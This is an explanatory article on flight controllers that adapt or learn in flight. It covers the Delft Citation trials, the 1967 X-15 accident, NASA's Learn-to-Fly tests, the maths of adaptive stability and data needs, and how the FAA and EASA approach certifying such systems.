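There is no established way to calculate safety margins for a controller that keeps changing, so Konatala and colleagues looked for variations of the simulated Citation that it would fly badly. The centre of gravity could move lengthwise by up to 5 centimetres, and the resistance to rolling (the moment of inertia) and the effect of the control surfaces could each change by up to 10%.

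A genetic algorithm then searched for the worst combination. It tried many combinations, kept those with the largest tracking errors, and mixed and altered them to produce the next set. The team adjusted the controller's settings to make it perform better on the worst aircraft found. The full procedure repeats the search and adjustment until the search finds no unacceptable case.

This is more demanding than random testing because the search is designed to find failures, but it only covers the ranges the team chose. An elevator 10% stronger than expected is not a hard case for a controller that measures the elevator's effect itself. The two pitch failures came from this measurement, and the team had no accurate models of the Citation's sensors for testing it in simulation.

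They also simulated flight at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second. The controller followed commands less accurately at lower speeds, where the control surfaces have less effect. Adjusting Q to the pressure of the oncoming air made the errors more even across speeds, so the team used this adjustment in the flights.

### How trials ended, and whether the aircraft broke a limit

The engineers could switch the controller off from one laptop while a second displayed live data. The display included a "watchdog" that compared the model's predictions with the measured motion, so someone could step in if the model deteriorated. The warning was imperfect, since one pitch trial met its specification despite large prediction errors. The team doesn't describe an automatic cut-off like the X-62A's trip system, although the fly-by-wire system inherited safety protections from the autopilot.

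None of the papers explains how the failed trials ended. An engineer may have switched the controller off, a pilot may have taken over, or the trial may have run to its planned end.

Konatala and colleagues also don't report whether the aircraft broke a flight limit, so the number of constraint violations during training in the air is unknown. The seven failed trials don't give that number, because an aircraft can follow its commands poorly, or drift out of level flight, and still be well within its limits. The two trials with the wrong sign are the hardest to classify. Konatala and colleagues write that the aircraft entered an "off-nominal flight condition", and they use nearly the same phrase when they define loss of control as leaving the normal flight envelope. But they give no maximum pitch angle, load or loss of height for these trials.

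### What the team did not verify

Of the 15 specifications in the verification paper, the team marked 11 as verified. The other four were:

- disturbance rejection, or whether the controller still learns properly in wind and turbulence;
- response quality, meaning how quickly the aircraft reaches a commanded rate, how far it overshoots, and what error remains;
- fault tolerance, which the team wanted to assess with engine failures;
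- handling qualities, or how well the aircraft responds from a pilot's point of view.

Turbulence matters especially for a controller like this one because it moves the aircraft even when the controls are still, and a program with a short memory may wrongly attribute that motion to the elevator. Konatala and colleagues describe a compromise between "curiosity" and sensitivity, because a model that reacts quickly to a real change in the aircraft will also react quickly to gusts and noise.

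The flights did not test fault tolerance, the controller's main purpose. Lowering the landing gear is a mild, familiar change that leaves all the controls working. A failed engine pulls the nose to one side, and a jammed control surface may take away a control that the controller relies on. The pilots and the controller also never flew the aircraft together, because the computer supplied every command. The team acknowledges that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US national airspace.

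The team does not appear to have published any flights of this controller after December 2023. Student theses at Delft have continued some of the work on the open problems. Jansen (*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, 2024) examined handling qualities and stability for the same aircraft. Neumark (*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, 2025) trained a neural-network policy in simulation and emulated its transfer to the real Citation, also in simulation. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, 2026) returned to the goal of coping with failures.

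DLR has meanwhile flown adaptive control on an uncrewed aircraft. *German researchers flight test AI-controlled morphing wings* (Sampson, 2026) reports the first flights of shape-changing wings under an adaptive AI control system. According to DLR's *Morphing structures and artificial intelligence* (2026), these trials mainly demonstrated basic airworthiness and showed that the systems worked together.

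## The X-15 accident and the rules for aircraft that learn in flight

The Citation's controller learned for about a minute at a time, with pilots ready to take over. The X-15's controller adjusted itself throughout every flight, and in 1967 it contributed to a fatal accident. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

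The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried aloft and released. The three aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching Mach 6.7 and an altitude of 108 kilometres. Only the third, X-15-3, had Honeywell's self-adjusting controller, the MH-96.

### How the MH-96 adjusted itself

An aircraft's control surfaces lose their effect as the air gets thinner. If the pressure of the oncoming air falls to a tenth, a surface has to move ten times as far to produce the same turning force. On the X-15 this pressure ranged from about 90 kilopascals to almost nothing. In simplified form, the MH-96 moved each surface according to

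surface movement = K × (desired rotation rate − measured rotation rate),

where K is the gain. Engineers usually work out suitable gains for each flight condition beforehand. The MH-96 instead raised K until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then tried to keep it there. To do so it calculated

y = |filtered command| − k_set.

The filter let through only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k_set was the largest acceptable oscillation. The controller lowered K when y was positive and raised it when y was negative.

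The MH-96 was an adaptive controller, not a reinforcement learning system. It adjusted one gain for each axis by a fixed rule, and it had no reward to maximise and did not explore. But it shares a difficulty with online learning, because at any moment it might be using gains that nobody had tested in those conditions.

The X-15-3's adaptive control system worked well for years. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that pilots generally rated the aircraft as highly as the other two X-15s or higher, especially during re-entry. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the aircraft responded in nearly the same way across almost all aerodynamic flight conditions, and that engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to design the system. It also lists two weaknesses: a pilot's commands or stray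 signals could lower the gain at a bad moment, and the gain could exceed its critical value, which made the aircraft's motions grow.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the events second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 27 kilometres, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that the computer and instrument warning lights had come on. He then rocked the wings, as planned, but banked further than intended, and the nose began to drift to the right.

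By the top of the climb, at about 81 kilometres, the nose was 15 degrees off course. Adams switched to a second control stick, which fired small steering rockets directly, but he did not correct the drift. The main attitude display had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues think he reacted to it as if it were in the other mode. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

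After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel, at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that. By then the loads had reached 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

The dive was difficult for this kind of controller. The MH-96 raised its gains to the maximum at high altitude, where the control surfaces had almost no effect. The aircraft then fell from about 36 to 20 kilometres in 24 seconds, into air roughly twelve times as dense, where each degree of surface movement would have had about twelve times the effect at the same airspeed. The limit on how fast the surfaces can move makes such an oscillation worse, because a surface may still be moving one way when the controller needs it to go the other.

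### How much the controller was to blame

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident in 2008. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, dived and spun, and the gains oscillated, much as in the real flight. They concluded that the fault changed the aircraft too much for the MH-96 to compensate. Their *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) again examines how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the crash.

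Unlike the real X-15, the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, and its wing-rocking was not excessive. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript because they believed that no flight recording was available. The later NASA review used data that the aircraft had transmitted to the ground.

That review finds more causes outside the controller. Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to the wingtip equipment, which managers had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the warnings appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) adds that power supply and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions.

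The MH-96 therefore didn't start the accident, but its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

The 64 earlier flights had no loss like this, but by the rule of three they were still compatible with a loss rate of almost 5% per flight. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes after release, so all 65 totaled roughly 13 hours.

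### NASA's Learn-to-Fly tests

Half a century later, NASA tried a more ambitious form of adaptation on uncrewed aircraft. In *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, Snyder, Bacon and colleagues describe a controller that starts with very little information about an aircraft, builds an aerodynamic model from flight data, and uses that model to fly. They distinguish this from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns directly which actions work. They consider reinforcement learning an expensive approach to flight control because of the high cost of failures.

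The first aircraft, E1, was a radio-controlled propeller plane. The pilot took off, climbed, switched on the experimental controller and took over again to land. The controller started with a model from a completely different aircraft of similar size, but it still navigated successfully between waypoints.

The team then made E1 unstable in pitch by adding a hidden feedback signal to one elevator. With the larger of two instabilities, the pilot could barely control the aircraft, even with full or nearly full stick movements. Under the learning controller, the aircraft oscillated in pitch a few times, then settled into smooth, level flight after the controller identified the instability from the flight data.

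A simpler controller, which flew on E1 only once, used frozen results from the learning phase. The aircraft flew well when the pilot handed over at the target speed of 55 knots. Later in the flight, the pilot handed over at half that speed. Control surfaces have only about a quarter of their effect at that speed, so the frozen gains were much higher (0.5 for roll, compared with 0.06 before). When the automatic throttle brought the aircraft back to 55 knots, it went into an unstable roll oscillation, and the pilot took over. Freezing a controller makes it easier to test, but this one was safe only near the speed where it was frozen.

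The second aircraft, a glider called Woodstock, dropped from a balloon with no pilot to stabilise it first. NASA lost it on both flights. On the first, the controller immediately commanded the nose up, which raised the movable tail into the balloon's support structure and disabled it. On the second, the glider cleared the balloon and began to recover, but it had to turn early because the test range was small, and it stalled. A faulty altimeter then triggered a landing mode that kept the nose up and prolonged the stall.

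Two losses in two flights are compatible with any loss rate above about 22%. The launch, the altimeter and the test range all contributed, so the losses don't reflect the learning method alone. They do show how little time a learner may have, since Woodstock had to learn as it fell. E1, by contrast, had a pilot, a stable starting point and a switch back to ordinary control.

### The controller that flies is not the one that passed the tests

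If a controller keeps changing, engineers can't test every version before it flies. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O’Shea and colleagues (2023) warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier skills when it trains on new data. A controller that adapted to ice on the wings might then fly worse in clear air.

One reply is to prove that the learning rule is safe, which covers every version it can produce. Suppose the pitch rate x obeys

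dx/dt = ax + bu,

where u is the elevator command and a is unknown. The controller uses u = −θx and adjusts θ while it flies. Its goal is to make the aircraft behave like a reference model, dx_m/dt = −cx_m, with c positive. Let θ* be the unknown setting that would match the model exactly, and let e = x − x_m be the error. Then

de/dt = −ce − b(θ − θ*)x.

The rule for learning is dθ/dt = γex, where γ sets the speed of learning. Now define

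V = e²/2 + b(θ − θ*)²/(2γ).

In the derivative of V, the terms containing θ − θ* cancel, leaving dV/dt = −ce². V therefore never grows, and the error e stays below a limit set by the initial error in θ. With b = 1, γ = 4 and an initial error of 2 in θ, the pitch rate stays within 1 unit of the model.

The proof holds only if b is positive, so the designers must know which way the elevator moves the nose. The Citation's controller had this direction wrong in two trials. The proof also assumes that the elevator can always deliver the command. Dydek and colleagues' redesigned X-15 controller relaxes this assumption. When a control surface reaches its limit, part of the error does not come from the controller's settings, so their program calculates that part and learns only from the rest. The redesigned controller also adds its adjustments to a conventional controller instead of replacing it.

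In simulation, the new controller recovered from the 80% loss that the MH-96 could not handle. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because the simulation used an assumed fault and did not include the pilot's confusion, the misleading display or the arcing motor.

### Stability margins are hard to define

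Engineers normally require a flight controller to have stability margins, meaning that it would remain stable with a somewhat higher gain or a somewhat longer delay. Take a simple loop in which the controller corrects an error x, but its information is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

This loop is stable only if kτ < π/2. With a gain k of 5 per second, the delay τ can be up to 0.31 seconds. With a gain of 20, the limit is 0.08 seconds. On the Citation, the measured angle of attack reached the computer about 0.1 seconds late, so the loop would be stable at the lower gain but not at the higher one.

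A controller that adapts from 5 to 20 has no single stability margin. Checking the margin at each moment isn't enough, because switching between controllers that are each stable can still destabilise an aircraft. Learning faster, by raising γ from 4 to 100, cuts the largest possible error in the proof above from 1 to 0.2, but a real controller with delayed sensors may then react to old information before the effect of its last correction appears. The MH-96 was designed to keep its margin small by holding the gain close to the point of instability.

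In *Guaranteed margins and performance for an adaptive flight control system*, Dydek developed ways to calculate margins during adaptation and applied them to the X-15. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) present a method that combines fast adaptation with guaranteed robustness. It estimates changes in the aircraft quickly but smooths the resulting commands before they reach the control surfaces. NASA has flown a controller of this type on a scaled aircraft. These guarantees apply to adaptive controllers with a known mathematical structure and don't automatically extend to a neural network that learns by trial and error.

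### Learning requires movements that disturb the flight

The size of the test movements limits how well a program can estimate a control surface's effect. Suppose one degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second, and each measurement has random noise of 0.1 degrees per second. With 100 test movements of 0.1 degrees, the standard error of the estimated effect is

0.1 / (0.1 × √100) = 0.1,

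or 20% of the true value. If the movements are only 0.01 degrees, the standard error is 1, twice the effect itself, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

A good controller makes this harder because it suppresses disturbances, including the test movements. Snyder and colleagues call this a paradox. In simulations of Woodstock, some estimates of the surfaces' effects were wrong by 30 to 50%, which they attribute partly to the controller damping out the movements needed to build the model. For a while, the interaction between learning and control also made one or more surfaces buzz at high frequency. The team never fully identified the source, but changing which terms the model could include stopped the buzzing.

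The disturbance can be small, though. Learn-to-Fly added small, independent test signals to the surface commands, and on E1 the controller and the model ran at the same time without apparent trouble. The rule in the proof above keeps the error bounded while θ is still wrong, so it doesn't need to find the correct θ.

The program can also use more of its past data, so that it needs fewer new movements. Learn-to-Fly summarised all its past data in a compact matrix, whereas the Citation's controller relied on about a quarter of a second of data. But an estimate based on a long record changes slowly after damage. If a control surface loses half its effect after a minute of learning, and old and new data count equally, the estimate of that effect will have fallen by only 7% ten seconds later.

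### A failed lesson may destroy the aircraft

Usually, the program may learn only where a pilot or a safety filter can rescue the aircraft. But the rescuer must be able to fly the aircraft, and the main argument for learning on board is that an ordinary controller may not be able to after serious damage. Konatala and colleagues point out that loss of control in flight is a leading cause of accidents in commercial aviation. If a control surface loses 80% of its effect and an ordinary controller keeps the same gain, the controller's corrections are only a fifth as strong. In the 1990s, a self-designing controller that could accommodate failures flew successfully on VISTA, the F-16 that later became the X-62A.

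Learning in flight makes flying safer overall only if it prevents more losses of damaged aircraft than it causes among healthy ones. Suppose serious damage occurs once per million flight hours, and half of the damaged aircraft are lost with an ordinary controller but only a tenth with a learning one. Learning then prevents 0.4 losses per million hours. If it runs on every flight, its mistakes must cause fewer than 0.4 losses of undamaged aircraft per million hours.

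Switching learning on only after damage would greatly reduce the exposure. But the aircraft would have to detect the damage reliably, and the program would have to start learning in an emergency. Woodstock ran out of time in a situation like this, while E1 recovered with altitude to spare. So the case for learning on board is strongest when the ordinary controller has already failed and the aircraft is still high enough to experiment.

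### Three billion hours without a failure

The usual target for large passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to flights, so showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would accumulate 8.77 million hours a year, so the test would take about 340 years. If one failure occurred during the test, it would need about 4.7 billion hours, or 540 years.

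Every change to the policy resets the count of flight hours to zero. If engineers updated the policy every month, the same fleet would fly about 730,000 hours on each version. Even without a failure, engineers could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 4 per million hours, a limit some 4,000 times the target. A controller that learns separately on every aircraft never accumulates many hours on any one version.

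Testers could instead count hours for the learning rule. If the program erased everything after each flight, as the Citation's did after each trial, each flight would test the same process from the same starting point. But the billion-hour target would still apply, and a program that remembered earlier flights would start each flight from a different point.

Manufacturers cannot show such a rate by testing alone, even for an ordinary autopilot, so they also rely on knowledge of the design and on independent backups. Suppose a learning controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor fails to catch one such error in 100,000. A catastrophe would then occur about once per billion hours. Engineers would need 30,000 hours without an error to support the first figure and 300,000 successful interventions to support the second, many of which they could stage in a simulator.

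Multiplying the failure probabilities of the learner and the monitor is valid only if they fail independently. A monitor that uses a model of the intact aircraft may fail after damage, when the learner is also most likely to make mistakes.

### The rules in the United States

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers may collect flight data and train an updated version of a learned AI, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. This would allow engineers to retrain the AI in civil aircraft between flights, as the X-62A's engineers did, though probably not overnight.

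The FAA writes that for AI that keeps learning, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so developers would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests new regulations may be needed, for instance to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

A company could still propose a controller that learns in flight. US regulations require a manufacturer to show that a system does its job and that its possible failures are acceptable, whatever technology it uses. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but says that existing guidance on how to comply is inadequate. It settles the details with companies project by project. The company would have to devise a convincing safety case with no accepted method to follow. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market even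 for AI in general.

The agency wants to begin with less critical functions, experimental aircraft and small drones.

### The rules in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its approach to AI in a series of non-binding concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA limited it to an initial set of machine-learning techniques and left reinforcement learning for later. Issue 02 also applies only to models that are frozen before approval, which excludes controllers that learn in operation. Konatala and colleagues considered their own controller too autonomous for EASA's guidance at the time.

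EASA followed with Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA still lists the paper as a proposal.

Adding reinforcement learning to the guidance does not by itself allow aircraft to learn in flight. The racing drone Swift, for example, learned by reinforcement learning but flew with fixed parameters. EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning but not learning in operation.

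mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. The proposal would instead define the conditions in which the system may operate and add safeguards. It would also allow a slightly lower level of assurance for AI that makes flying safer overall, but not where a failure would be catastrophic. If that remains in the final version, a learning flight controller could not use its benefits after damage to justify weaker evidence about its own worst failures.

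EASA is developing its binding rules separately. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). AIN quotes EASA as supporting "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

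Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal was due to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

Manufacturers will also need an agreed engineering method. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In Issue 02, EASA listed it as still in development and planned to draw on it for ways to comply. The work has concentrated on supervised learning with models that stay fixed in use, so the standard would help a company certify a frozen image-recognition system but not a policy that changes in flight.

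### Whether the FAA has certified an adaptive controller

In June 2024, Konatala and colleagues noted that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system, and there is no sign that it has certified one since. Many certified aircraft change their control gains with speed or altitude, but they use values that engineers calculated and tested beforehand.

Most of the obstacles that Konatala and colleagues list are technical. They include the lack of agreed specifications, of proofs that an adaptive controller can't become unstable, of sufficiently realistic simulations and of effective monitoring tools. Guidance from the FAA or EASA could settle the specifications, but researchers would still have to develop the proofs, simulations and monitoring tools.
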